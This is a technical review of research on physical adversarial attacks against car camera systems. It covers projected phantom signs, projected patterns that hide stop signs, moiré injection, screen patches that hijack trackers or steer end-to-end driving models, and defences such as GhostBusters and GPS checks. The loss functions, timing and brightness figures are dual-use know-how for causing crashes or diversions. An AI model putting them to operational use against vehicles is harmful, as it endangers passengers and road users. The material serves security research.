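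In tests with a white projection screen and a car moving at about 25 km/h, the device recognised the signs in every colour scheme the researchers tried, including black and white. It rejected all seven signs with the wrong outline, among them a triangle and a star. The researchers also projected 21 speed limits that don't exist on real roads. The device ignored 15 of them, although the researchers concluded that it does not ignore such signs. It read most of the others as a similar real limit, for example 88 as 80 and 180 as 110, as a classifier limited to a fixed list of signs would.

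A year later, an overlapping team at the same university, Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, extended the tests to cars that can act on what they detect. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two generations of the Tesla Model X as well as the Mobileye device in *Phantom of the ADAS* (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system). The table includes the drone test from the earlier paper.

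| System | False object | Where it appeared | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Speed-limit sign | Projection from a drone, on a city road with a 30 km/h limit | Display showed a limit of 90 km/h |
| Mobileye 630 | Road sign | Advertisement on a screen | False notification |
| Tesla Model X, hardware 2.5 | Pedestrian | Projection on a closed road | Car braked from 18 to 14 mph |
| Tesla Model X, hardware 3 | Stop sign, for half a second | Advertisement on a 42-inch television | Car stopped in the middle of the road |

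These demonstrations cover every step from the displayed image to the braking of a production car, which few of the sticker attacks have done. They don't show how often a car would react in ordinary traffic.

### Why no other sensor overruled the camera

The researchers attribute the error to how object detectors are trained. Detectors learn to match the outlines, edges and colours of real objects, which a good picture also has. The training images contain no projections labelled as fake, so the detector never learns to distinguish projections from real objects.

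A car with other sensors could in principle notice that a projected pedestrian has no depth. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue more generally that a false reading matters only if it still has an effect after the car combines data from its sensors. The Model X had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors but still braked. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, treating an object as real even if only the camera has detected it.

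Such a policy is reasonable if the car cannot tell a fake from a missed echo. Let $p$ be the probability that the pedestrian is real, $C_h$ the cost of hitting a pedestrian and $C_b$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

$$p\,C_h > (1-p)\,C_b$$

If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever $p$ is above about 0.1%. A missing radar echo would have to be extremely strong evidence to lower $p$ below that, but people reflect radar weakly. Other manufacturers seem to weigh the two errors differently, judging by the Toyota whose emergency braking ignored cardboard boxes in tests by Sato and colleagues.

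Extra sensors help even less with false road signs, because real signs are also flat and radar cannot detect what they show. A billboard is a solid object, so if the false sign appears on one, a depth measurement would also show something there. The only clue is the sign's location, and to use it the car needs a map of real signs or some ability to recognize advertisements.

### How briefly the picture can appear

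In the Mobileye tests, the device accepted a sign displayed for 100 milliseconds, but shorter displays failed. The paper does not state the camera's frame rate, but at 30 frames per second, 100 milliseconds would be about three frames. That would be quicker than the six-detection tracker setting that Jia and colleagues cite.

For the Tesla, the team made 24 videos in which a stop sign appeared for between one frame and one second. They varied when it appeared so that the result would not depend on lucky timing. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames of the projector. The conditions were favourable, with the sign on a white screen two metres in front of the car.

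Published summaries differ on the shorter times. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarises an article in Wired, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. The project page of Nassi and colleagues gives 0.125 seconds for a Tesla that stopped at a billboard. The car may sometimes react to an image that short, but the detailed account of the billboard test describes a sign shown for 0.5 seconds, and the figure backed by a documented measurement is 0.416 seconds.

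Some commercial cars keep detected signs in memory, so an attacker doesn't have to display a false sign for the whole approach.

### Does the attack need darkness, and would the driver notice?

Jing and colleagues objected that false object images work only in the dark and that drivers can easily notice them. Both objections apply well to a pedestrian projected onto a road, because sunlight washes out the projection and a glowing figure on the asphalt is easy to notice.

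The evidence on darkness is less clear for signs. Nassi and colleagues made 20 drives in each hour of the day and fooled the Mobileye at all hours, though more often in the evening and at night. They projected onto a white screen, which is close to ideal for projection, so the result may not hold for a wall or a tree. A digital billboard avoids the problem because it is bright enough to read in daylight.

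The attack avoids drivers' notice mainly by showing the false sign briefly. A stop sign that appears in one corner of a moving advertisement for half a second is easy to miss, and a driver who does see it may not connect it with the car's sudden braking. The researchers also developed an algorithm that places the sign in the least noticeable part of a video. These methods make the attack plausible, but measuring how many drivers notice the sign would provide stronger evidence. The test billboard was a television in the middle of a campus road, closer and more central than most roadside advertising. A real attacker would also have to break into a billboard's computer, which the researchers deliberately did not attempt.

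*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who breaks into a computer network and adds a disguised road sign to an advertisement before it is printed. The poster works in daylight, and the attacker never has to visit the site. But unlike a briefly displayed image, the sign stays in view for drivers to notice, and the poster remains as evidence.

### A detector for false signs

The researchers who ran the Tesla tests also built GhostBusters, a program that uses only the camera image to check whether a sign the car has detected is real. Four small neural networks each examine a different property, and a fifth combines their outputs.

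- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network checks the sign's texture, since a projection onto bricks or leaves picks up their pattern.
- Another network looks for unusual brightness.
- The depth network uses the apparent motion between frames, because near and far parts of a real scene shift by different amounts as the car moves, while a flat projection shifts as one piece.

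The team split the task because a single network would probably learn to rely on brightness alone, which an attacker could adjust. In a test on 5,108 images, the combined system caught 99.4% of the false signs without rejecting a real one, compared with 97.6% for a single network. It needed about 1.2 milliseconds per sign. Under eight standard white-box attacks, it was also considerably more accurate than any of its four networks alone.

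The researchers tuned the decision threshold to reach zero false alarms, so the true rate may be higher. Even without tuning, zero in 5,108 images would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,700, and the rate could be higher still because fewer than 5,108 of the images were real signs. The street footage came from night drives, and the false signs came from projections onto nine surfaces. A bright, sharp sign on a billboard in daylight lacks several of the clues that the networks learned, although its context may still reveal that it is false. The evaluation covered only signs, so it provides little evidence about projected pedestrians.

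### Projecting a pattern onto a real sign

A plain picture can only add an object. In *SLAP* (short-lived adversarial perturbations), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected an optimised pattern onto a real stop sign to hide it. An attacker can switch the pattern on for one particular car and then off again.

Projected light restricts the attacker more than ink does. It adds to the light already on the sign, and the sign's own colour determines how much of it comes back. The red area of a stop sign absorbs most green and blue light, so nearly everything projected there looks like a shade of red. The researchers therefore built a display-to-camera mapping, a learned model of how displayed colours will appear in the camera image. They projected a set of test colours onto a sign, filmed the results and trained a small neural network $\mathcal{P}$ to predict them. Since the network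 is differentiable, the optimiser can compute gradients through it:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,m}\Big[J\big(f(t+m\cdot\mathcal{P}(x,w))\big)\Big]+\lambda\lVert\mathcal{P}(x,w)-x\rVert_p+\mathrm{TV}(w)$$

Here $x$ is the sign and $w$ is the projected image. The program places the predicted result of the projection on a road background $t$ with a random size and angle $m$, and $J$ is the model's confidence that there is a stop sign. The second term limits the visible change. The last term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring cells of the pattern, which the camera would blur anyway.

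The team tested the method in a lecture theatre on two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which Eykholt and colleagues had attacked with stickers. They filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away at angles of up to 30 degrees. The table shows the share of frames in which each model missed the stop sign when the pattern was optimised against that model.

| Light on the sign | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
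|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The decline occurs because the projector brightens the sign proportionally less as ambient light increases. If the surroundings put $A$ lux on the sign and the projector can add up to $P$ lux, it can make a spot at most $(A+P)/A$ times brighter. The researchers' projector delivered about 800 lux, so the ratio is 7.7 at 120 lux of ambient light, 2.3 at 600 lux and 1.04 at 18,000 lux, the figure they give for a sunny day.

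Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that the attack is feasible below about 400 lux, which means on dark overcast days or around sunrise and sunset. However, it rarely fooled Mask R-CNN even at 300 lux. They also calculate that a projector costing over $44,000 could be no more than about 13 metres from the sign, even in dim light.

The researchers also drove a car towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, in about 120 lux and with the headlights on. The two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The patterns came from the indoor tests, so an attacker could prepare them in advance. However, the test used recorded video and did not include a driving system that could have retained an earlier detection of the sign or braked for it.

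How well the patterns transferred to other models also depended strongly on the light. Patterns built against either detector hid the sign from Google's commercial image-recognition service in all the frames tested at 120 lux, but in less than a quarter at 600 lux. The test used only frames from within 6 metres, because the service missed most signs further away even without an attack. Patterns built against YOLOv3 never fooled GTSRB-CNN at 120 lux, so success against one closed model is weak evidence of success against another.

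Some defences against stickers look for a small area with an unusually strong influence on the classification. They mostly failed against the projected image because it covers the whole sign. Training the classifiers on adversarial examples worked better. At 120 lux, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.06% for LISA-CNN and to 20% for GTSRB-CNN, while their accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than half a percentage point. These figures may overstate the protection because the retrained models were not tested against an attacker who optimises against them.

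A plain picture probably tolerates poor light better than an optimised pattern. The Mobileye accepted signs in the wrong colours as long as the outline was right, whereas a SLAP pattern depends on colours that daylight washes out.

### Signs that appear only in the camera image

The attacks described so far all put something visible in the scene, even if only briefly. The Moiré injection attack, proposed in 2024, is meant to make the camera record a traffic sign that a person looking at the same spot does not see. It exploits the way an image sensor samples fine detail.

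When a sensor takes readings too far apart to follow a set of fine stripes, the readings form much broader stripes that aren't in the scene. This moiré effect often spoils photographs of computer screens. The colour filter array makes it more likely, because the red and blue filters of a Bayer pattern occur only in every second column. If vertical stripes repeat 0.48 times per pixel, or once every 2.08 pixels, the red elements, which take 0.5 readings per pixel, record stripes with a frequency of $|0.48-0.5|=0.02$, or one every 50 pixels. Green filters occur in every column, so the green elements can still follow the fine stripes. Demosaicing combines these conflicting measurements into broad bands of false colour.

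A hidden shape is possible because sampling changes the frequency of the stripes but preserves small sideways shifts in them. With $f$ for the stripes' frequency, $f_s$ for the sampling frequency and $\varphi$ for the shift at each point,

$$\cos\big(2\pi f x+\varphi(x,y)\big)\ \longrightarrow\ \cos\big(2\pi (f-f_s)x+\varphi(x,y)\big)$$

If the fine stripes shift by a fraction of their width, too little for a person to notice, a broad band moves by the same fraction of its much greater width. In principle, a suitable pattern of shifts could produce the outline of a sign in the camera's image, while a person would see only an even texture.

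Earlier experiments support only part of this idea. *Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) tested neural networks on images and on photographs of those images displayed on several kinds of screen. The moiré patterns in some photographs caused wrong answers. But the patterns varied with the type and position of the camera, and causing an error is much easier than producing a particular sign.

Changing distance is a serious obstacle on the road, because the stripes' frequency in the image rises in proportion to their distance from the camera. Stripes that repeat 0.48 times per pixel at 24 metres repeat 0.5 times per pixel at 25 metres, where the broad bands disappear. At 20 metres they repeat 0.4 times per pixel, and the bands are only 10 pixels wide. A fixed pattern would therefore keep its intended shape over only a short stretch of the approach. The frequency also depends on the lens and the sensor's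 resolution, so a pattern tuned to one car's camera would probably fail on another's.

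## Screens that show adversarial patches to detectors and trackers

A printed adversarial patch has to work from every position the camera passes through, so its design is a compromise between many views. A monitor can show a different pattern for each viewing angle, or show a pattern for a fraction of a second between ordinary images. It can also be mounted on a lead vehicle, as in the JackZebra attack, which uses it to steer the car behind. Unlike a billboard with a plain picture of a pedestrian, a screen showing an adversarial patch can hide a real object or shift its apparent position, as well as add a false one.

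The main cost is contrast in daylight. Brighter light makes the pale and dark areas of a print brighter in the same proportion. A monitor's dark areas also reflect daylight, but its pale areas can add only as much light as the screen emits. If a screen has a full brightness of $L$ (in candelas per square metre) and reflects a share $\rho$ of the $E$ lux falling on it, the ratio between its brightest and darkest areas is

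$$1+\frac{\pi L}{\rho E}$$

A monitor with a brightness of 300 cd/m² that reflects 4% of the ambient light has a contrast ratio of about 340 at 70 lux, 3.9 at 8,000 lux and 2.2 at 20,000 lux. In the dark, the screen can be bright enough against its surroundings to cause glare. The camera also records the screen's colours differently from the values in the image file, so a pattern optimised without accounting for this will not be recorded as designed.

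### Switching patterns with the viewing angle

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to the back and left side of a parked car to stop the detector YOLOv2 from finding it. They had in mind uses such as hiding a parked car from a drone or a truck from a speed camera. In an underground car park, they moved around the car and filmed it with a phone from four metres away. A real attack would need a sensor to find the camera's position, but the researchers switched the patterns by hand.

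The researchers tried three white-box methods: lowering YOLOv2's score for whether a box contains any object, lowering its probability of "car", and lowering the product of the two. They also divided the training images by camera position and optimised a separate pattern for each group. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLOv2 did not report a car, using the best of the three methods in each case.

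| Part of the car in view | Patterns shown in turn | Frames with no car reported |
|---|---|---|
| Back, with one screen | 1 | 43.4% |
| Back, with two screens | 1 | 74.0% |
| Back, with two screens | 2 | 81.0% |
| Back, with two screens | 4 | 51.9% |
| Left side | 1 | 90.0% |
| Left side | 2 | 12.0% |
| A full quarter circle | Best combination from the tests above | 80.0% |

These results support using several screens more than they support switching patterns. Adding the second screen raised the success rate by 31 percentage points. Switching between two patterns then added 7 points at the back but made the attack on the side much less effective. The highest success rate, 90%, came from a pattern that never changed. One possible reason is that the researchers had only 471 training images, and dividing them among more patterns left fewer for each.

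The success rate also includes frames in which YOLOv2 reported the car as a bus or truck, a mistake that would matter little to a vehicle driving behind it. When the researchers optimised against all three vehicle classes, the attack still succeeded in 72% of frames, and the detector mostly reported a cake, boat, person or traffic light. A driving system would probably brake for some of those. The paper gives no miss rate for the car with its screens blank, so some of the effect may have come from the screens covering parts of the car.

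Outdoors at noon on a sunny day, the best success rate over the quarter circle fell from 80% to 23.2%. Hoory and colleagues attribute this to the bright surroundings and to sunlight reflecting off the screens into the camera. The patterns also worked on two other car models, in 71% and 51% of frames, but they fooled the closely related detector YOLOv3 in at most 13.8% of frames and did not transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN.

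### A screen away from the sign it attacks

In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) put a screen on a moving vehicle and used it to change how a detector classified a separate traffic sign. They tested this with two small robot cars meeting at an indoor intersection. One carried a seven-inch screen on its side. The other used a YOLOv5 detector fine-tuned on about 1,800 images of the team's own signs and robots. The screen was meant to make the detector report a stop sign in place of a go-straight, turn or pedestrian sign, so that the second car would stop and let the first through.

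A patch can affect the detection of a sign it doesn't touch because a detector also uses pixels outside the box it is labelling. How much it uses them depends on where the screen and the sign appear in the image. The researchers therefore recorded the robots from many positions, measured the distances with lidar, which uses laser light, and sorted the images into near, middle and far groups. They optimised one pattern for each group, and the attacking robot selected a pattern based on the other robot's position.

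To predict how the camera would record a pattern, the team trained a small neural network called SIT-Net (Screen Image Transformation Network). They showed a varied set of patch-like images on the screen, filmed them, and cropped and straightened the recordings. SIT-Net learned to turn each original image into its recorded version. During optimisation, each pattern passes through SIT-Net before the program inserts it into the scene, so the gradients account for the change in colour and contrast. Lovisotto and colleagues built a similar display-to-camera mapping for a projector, and EvilEye uses one for a small display placed in front of the lens.

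Without SIT-Net, the patterns still worked when software inserted them into recorded images, but their success rate on the real screen was zero. Chahe and colleagues found that the simulated patterns were sharper and clearer in colour than the ones the camera recorded. The attack therefore depended on modelling the display, at least for this screen and camera.

The researchers also needed the false stop sign to appear in the right place. A car with lidar can check whether there is a solid object where the detector reports one. A false sign in empty air would fail this check, but one at the position of the real sign would pass. The optimiser therefore maximises

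$$\mathcal{O}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_i\Big[p_i^{\text{stop}}\cdot p_i^{\text{object}}\cdot \mathrm{IoU}(b_i,\,b_{\text{sign}})\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, and $i$ runs over the candidate boxes that overlap the real sign. The two probabilities are the detector's confidence that box $b_i$ contains a stop sign and that it contains any object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Because the formula multiplies the three values, a confident stop-sign detection in the wrong place scores close to zero.

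This positional term is a sensible answer to the lidar check, but the paper reports no results without it, so its contribution is unknown. The main results cover about 1,000 frames for each type of sign. An attack counts as successful if the detector reports a stop sign in place of the real sign with a confidence above 0.5.

| Real sign | Screen, switching patterns | Screen, one fixed pattern | Printed patch | No patch |
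|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Switching raised the rate for every sign by 3 to 10 percentage points. The rates are averages, so although they look low, they don't show whether the successful frames came in runs long enough for a tracker to accept the false sign.

The comparison probably understates how well printed patches can work. Chahe and colleagues attribute the printed patches' failure to the limited range of printable colours, but they describe no equivalent of SIT-Net for printing, and the screen patterns also failed completely without SIT-Net. They report that the screen still worked outdoors at several times of day, with room for improvement in very harsh light, but they give no success rates for those tests.

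### How a shifted box hijacks a tracker

The screens used by Hoory and Chahe had to fool the detector in frame after frame. *Tracker hijacking*, an attack on the tracker by Jia and colleagues, produces a lasting effect from a few frames.

The tracker matches a new detection to an object if the detection's IoU with the object's predicted box is above a set threshold. This leaves room for a false box slightly to one side of the real one. If a box of width $w$ moves sideways by $d$, its IoU with the original is $(w-d)/(w+d)$. With a threshold of $T$, the largest shift that the tracker will accept is

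$$d_{\max}=w\,\frac{1-T}{1+T}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the false box can be up to a third of the car's width away. Once the tracker matches the false box to the car, it changes its estimate of the car's velocity to fit. The attack then makes the detector miss the car for a few frames. With no detection to correct it, the tracker keeps moving its prediction at the false velocity until the real car is too far from the prediction to be matched.

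The table shows an invented example with a threshold of 0.5 and a car 120 pixels wide that stays in the same place in the image. The attack shifts the car's box by 36 pixels in the first frame. In this example, the tracker then moves its estimate by 20 pixels and gives the car a sideways velocity of 15 pixels per frame.

| Frame | What the detector reports | Distance of the tracker's prediction from the real car | IoU of the prediction with the real car |
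|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A false box, 36 pixels to the side | 0 pixels | 1.00 |
| 2 | No car | 35 pixels | 0.55 |
| 3 | No car | 50 pixels | 0.41 |
| 4 | No car | 65 pixels | 0.30 |
| 5 | The real car again | 80 pixels | 0.20 |

If the real box came back in frame 2, it would still match the track, and the tracker could recover. By frame 5, the tracker treats the real car as a new object, and how long the error lasts depends on the tracker's thresholds for creating and dropping tracks.

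Jia and colleagues describe a *move-in* attack, in which a patch on a parked car shifts its track into the lane, so the approaching vehicle brakes for a car that seems to be cutting in. They also describe a *move-out* attack, in which a patch on the car ahead makes it seem to leave the lane, so the vehicle behind may hit it.

The effect of a move-in attack lasts much longer than that of a move-out attack. With the setting that Jia and colleagues cite (6 frames to create a track and 60 to drop it, at 30 frames per second), a move-in attack can leave a false car in place for two seconds after it ends, but a move-out attack leaves the real car untracked for only 0.2 seconds. A vehicle at 40 km/h travels 22 metres in two seconds and 2.2 metres in 0.2 seconds. A single move-out attack would therefore have to take effect when the two cars were already close.

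### Four altered frames in an advertisement

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ControlLoc*, say that Jia and colleagues got their near-perfect success rate by specifying the false boxes by hand instead of producing them with a patch. If so, the result shows what a perfect patch could do to the tracker, but not whether anyone can make one. When Ma, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the patch-making method from the earlier paper's appendix, it hijacked the tracker in about 21% of digital tests and in none of the physical ones.

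It is difficult to make a patch that both removes the car's real box and creates a similar one at a chosen distance from it. The older method added these goals together in a single loss. Depending on how much weight each goal had, the car's box vanished, stayed where it was or turned into several boxes. *ControlLoc* works on one goal at a time. It adjusts the confidence scores until the false box is the only one left around the car, then corrects that box's position and shape, and returns to the scores if the real box reappears. Before this, it searches for the place on the back of the car where a patch has the most influence, which in one comparison raised the success rate from 20% for a random position to 85%.

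On recorded driving videos, the attack in *ControlLoc* hijacked the track in an average of 98.1% of tests and took an average of 2.8 frames. The tests combined four detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOX and the one in Baidu's Apollo) with four trackers. The attacker needs white-box access to the detector but only needs to know the tracker's conditions for a match.

For the physical tests, Ma and colleagues displayed the patches on a 32-inch monitor on the back of a real car. The monitor played an ordinary advertisement with four altered frames: one to shift the car's bounding box and three to hide it. At 30 frames per second, these four frames would last about 0.13 seconds. Ma and colleagues say the result is almost indistinguishable from a normal advertisement. A viewer might still notice a flicker, but would be unlikely to see what caused it.

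The researchers filmed the monitor while driving towards it at a constant speed, using a camera with the same focal length and resolution as Apollo's. They then ran the recordings through Apollo's detector and tracker. Two driving paths tested the move-out attack, and two others, further to the side, tested the move-in attack. The four paths, three light levels and six backgrounds gave 72 combinations, each recorded five times. An attack succeeded if, when it ended, the real car no longer matched any existing track. The table averages the results over backgrounds and paths.

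| Light | Move-out | Move-in | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 20,000 lux | 75% | 78% | 77% |
| Cloudy, about 8,000 lux | 75% | 98% | 87% |
| Night, about 70 lux | 62% | 83% | 73% |

The overall average was 79%. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower rates in sunshine to the screen being dimmer relative to its surroundings, and the lower rates at night to glare. Sunshine weakened this attack much less than the one tested by Hoory and colleagues, even though the tracker attack must succeed in several frames in a row. The two studies used different screens, detectors and viewing angles. Whether the sun shines directly on the screen may also matter, and a single light measurement doesn't capture that.

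The attack also depends on timing. If the camera and the video both run at 30 frames per second, the camera will usually capture each altered picture in about one frame, but an exposure can overlap two pictures. A camera that records only 10 frames per second could miss the shifted box. The high success rate suggests that the timing usually worked with this equipment, but other combinations of camera and screen may work less well. An advertisement that repeats the sequence would give the attacker more chances.

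### Does the attack need a monitor?

In a 2024 preprint of *ControlLoc*, Ma and colleagues put a printed patch, 29 inches square, on the back of a car and reported success in 77.5% of recordings, almost the same as with the monitor. This result makes it hard to accept the 2025 paper's argument that a printed patch cannot work because the attack needs one pattern to shift the box and another to hide it. The earlier experiment was smaller, with 40 recordings against 360, and used different locations. Still, it suggests that the monitor's main advantage is concealment, since a printed patch stays in view the whole time.

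The printed patch worked better in bright light, with 85% success at about 30,000 lux and 70% at about 600 lux. This is expected of a surface that reflects light, but the difference is only three recordings out of 20.

### From a false track to a crash

To find out how a hijacked track would affect a vehicle, Ma and colleagues ran Apollo in a driving simulator at speeds from 10 to 70 km/h, with other traffic, rain and fog. They measured how the hijacked tracks had moved in the physical tests and inserted similar movements into Apollo, so the simulated car was not responding to images of the monitor.

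The paper's abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and needless emergency stops in 96.3%, but the section describing the experiment gives 72.1% for the move-out attack and 82.9% for the move-in attack. There were no collisions or needless emergency stops without an attack.

Move-out attacks generally worked better at higher speeds, because a slow car might not reach the vehicle ahead before the effect wore off. But a move-in attack could fail at high speed, because the car drove past before the false track had moved far enough to make it brake. The collision rate therefore depends heavily on how long the effect lasts and how close the vehicles are at the start. The simulation took the effect's duration from physical tests in which the approaching car did not react to the attack.

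A depth sensor is a greater obstacle to this attack than to the one by Chahe and colleagues. Their false stop sign occupied the place of a real object, but a hijacked track moves away from the real car into space where lidar would detect nothing. When Ma and colleagues tested Apollo with several sensors, the attack still succeeded in 76.8% of runs with the camera as the main sensor, but Apollo could often correct the error when lidar was the main sensor.

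Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial driving system, and they acknowledge that earlier attacks have had limited effect on such systems. They suggest that Tesla's cars may be vulnerable because the software keeps track of objects for a short time after something blocks them from view. This memory is part of what makes hijacking possible, but an attacker would also need a patch that controls where Tesla's own detector places a box. None of the three studies showed that a patch could do this if the attacker had no access to the detector's internals.

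## A screen on a lead vehicle that steers the car behind

The JackZebra attack is meant to take a self-driving car to the wrong place without a crash. The attacker drives ahead of the victim, and a screen on the back of the attacker's vehicle shows adversarial patches that make the victim follow the attacker's route. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the attack as a threat to robotaxi passengers who don't know the city and to vehicles that carry cash. JackZebra targets end-to-end driving models, whereas Ma and colleagues, who also put a screen on the back of a car, targeted an object detector and a tracker.

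### Why an end-to-end model is a different target

An attack on an object detector can change the steering only if its effect carries through the tracker and the planner. An end-to-end model outputs the path directly, often as a row of waypoints (points the car should pass through over the next few seconds). A simple controller then turns the path into steering and speed. The attacker can therefore optimise a patch for a particular steering response, such as a slight left turn. Even small errors matter, because their effect builds up as the car moves. At 30 km/h, a heading that is wrong by 3 degrees moves a car almost 0.9 metres sideways in two seconds.

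Besides the camera image, the model receives navigation data, such as the position of the next point on the route, and it computes a new path many times a second. A patch has to outweigh the navigation data for as long as the turn lasts, or the car returns to its own route. The patch also fills little of the image. With the camera that Sun and colleagues simulated, the whole back of a 1.8-metre-wide car takes up about 5% of the image's width at a distance of 12 metres.

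Researchers first attacked such models with billboards. *DeepBillboard* (2018) tested misleading billboard images on recorded videos, including some of deliberately abnormal driving to approximate what a misled car's camera would record. *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) used a simulated car that could steer in response to the images. A camera on the billboard estimated the approaching car's position, and the billboard displayed the image optimised for that position. The changing images made a car that was driving straight ahead turn onto the wrong side of the road, even in heavy rain. A single fixed image could not do this, but it could make a car miss a right turn.

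Sun and colleagues call JackZebra the first attack of its kind and do not cite Patel and colleagues, who had already steered a car along a chosen path with a display that responded to the car's movements. JackZebra adds a display that travels with the victim, so the attack can continue through several intersections.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks another type of end-to-end model, the generative planner, through the component that scores possible paths.

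### Preparing the patches and choosing between them

Before the drive, JackZebra's optimiser makes a separate patch for each of five steering responses: straight ahead, and a slight or sharp turn to either side. This requires the weights of the victim model or a similar one. Sun and colleagues call the attack "graybox" because the attacker doesn't know the victim's planned route or its live outputs, but by the usual definition the attacker has white-box access to the model.

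Athalye and colleagues made their patterns robust by averaging over many views. JackZebra's optimiser also samples many scenes, but within them it looks for the patch that works best under the worst conditions:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{b,\,n}\ L\big(f(x_{\delta}+b,\ s+n),\ y^*\big)$$

Here $x_\delta$ is a camera image containing the patch $\delta$, $s$ is the navigation data and other inputs, and $y^*$ is the path the attacker wants. The loss $L$ is small when the model $f$ outputs that path. The program repeatedly searches for the small changes to the patch's surroundings ($b$) and to the inputs in $s$ ($n$) that weaken the patch most, then improves the patch under those conditions. Including the navigation data makes sense because the patch has to outweigh it.

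During the drive, a feedback loop chooses which patch to show. A rear-facing camera locates the victim relative to the lead vehicle, and the lead vehicle's GPS position shows where both are relative to the attacker's route. If the victim is too far to the left, the screen shows a patch for a right turn, and the turn is sharper when the error is larger. The loop responds the same way whatever caused the error.

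In one simulated run, the victim was supposed to turn left at an intersection while the lead vehicle drove straight. The screen began with the patch for driving straight. When the victim started to drift left, the loop switched to the patch for a slight right turn, then switched back once the victim had crossed the intersection.

As the paper describes the calculation, the camera measures the direction to the victim car, not the direction the car is facing. The loop may therefore respond late when the car starts to turn.

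### How often the diversion worked in simulation

Sun and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They took 13 ordinary routes and planned three diversions for each. The diversions passed through one to three intersections and went a different way from the original route at every one. An attack succeeded if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's chosen endpoint before a time limit.

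The researchers attacked two driving agents, each consisting of a model and the software that turns its output into driving commands. SimLingo is built on a model that processes both images and language, while TCP (Trajectory-guided Control Prediction) uses a smaller, more conventional network. The attack diverted each agent on 34 of 39 routes, or 87%. Between 73% and 79% of patch switches moved the steering in the intended direction, so the loop often had to correct for a patch that had not worked.

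The attack succeeded less often on routes with more intersections. Against TCP, it worked on 13 of 14 routes with one intersection and 21 of the other 25. If the attack had an independent 93% chance of success at each intersection, it would succeed on 86% of routes with two intersections and 80% of routes with three, which is consistent with the 21 of 25 observed. At that rate, it would succeed on slightly less than half of routes with ten intersections.

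The tested diversions were also short. In the run described above, the victim reached the attacker's "destination" about two seconds into the drive, according to the paper's timings. At city speeds, that is just past the intersection. The run shows control over one turn, but taking a passenger across a city would involve many more.

Some failures had little to do with the patches. The simulator crashed, red lights or other vehicles separated the two cars, or the road was too narrow. In another case, the turn was sharper than any patch in the set could produce.

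None of the paper's six groups of experiments tests whether the victim would have followed a lead car with a blank screen. A model trained on ordinary driving might tend to follow the car ahead, and the results don't separate that tendency from the effect of the patches. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparable control in its tests of road patches designed to stop a simulated car. The optimised patch stopped the car driven by the agent TCP in all three trials, while a patch of random noise did not stop it.

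### A GPS rule that can overrule the model

Wong and colleagues also tried to steer cars in CARLA with fixed patches, but these attacks initially failed. One target was the driving agent TCP. The patches changed the direction that TCP's model predicted, but they hardly changed the steering command because of an extra rule in this version of the agent. If the model's path points too far away from the next GPS point on the route, the agent ignores the path and steers towards that point.

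The researchers then replaced the model's prediction with a constant left turn, as a perfect patch might, and the car still stayed in its lane. The patch pushed TCP out of its lane only when they switched off the rule. They calculate that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in one of CARLA's towns. NEAT, another agent with such a rule, resisted the patch even with the rule switched off, probably because of its steering controller.

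These results are hard to reconcile with 34 successful diversions out of 39 against TCP. JackZebra's screen stays in view longer than a fixed patch, but this can't fully explain the difference because a constant false prediction also failed. Sun and colleagues used a different release of TCP, and they describe only a controller for turning its waypoints into steering. Most likely, this release had no such rule, or had one that rarely took effect.

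If so, a simple check against the planned route might prevent many of these diversions. But Wong and colleagues cite earlier research which found that GPS rules can cause errors in ordinary driving. A less intrusive navigation system could alert the passenger or operator after a missed turn. Sun and colleagues recommend defences that compare the camera's view with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors.

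### Heavy rain and low sun

Sun and colleagues repeated one randomly chosen diversion under 14 combinations of weather and light. The victim followed the whole route in 11 of them. Two of the three failures happened at noon and at sunset in heavy rain, when rain and water on the road blurred the camera's view of the patch. The third happened at a cloudy sunset, when low sunlight reflected off the back of the lead vehicle and temporarily changed the patch's colours.

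The optimisation method may explain why these conditions were difficult. Its worst-case step changes the surroundings and the other inputs but not the patch, whereas in all three failures the weather or light altered how the patch looked. The researchers varied the patch's brightness, contrast and sharpness, at least for their physical test, but the simulated rain and reflections may have gone beyond that range.

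The test used only one route, so it shows which conditions can stop the attack but not how often they would. Daylight made other screen attacks less successful, and this test can't show whether a real screen would be bright enough in those conditions.

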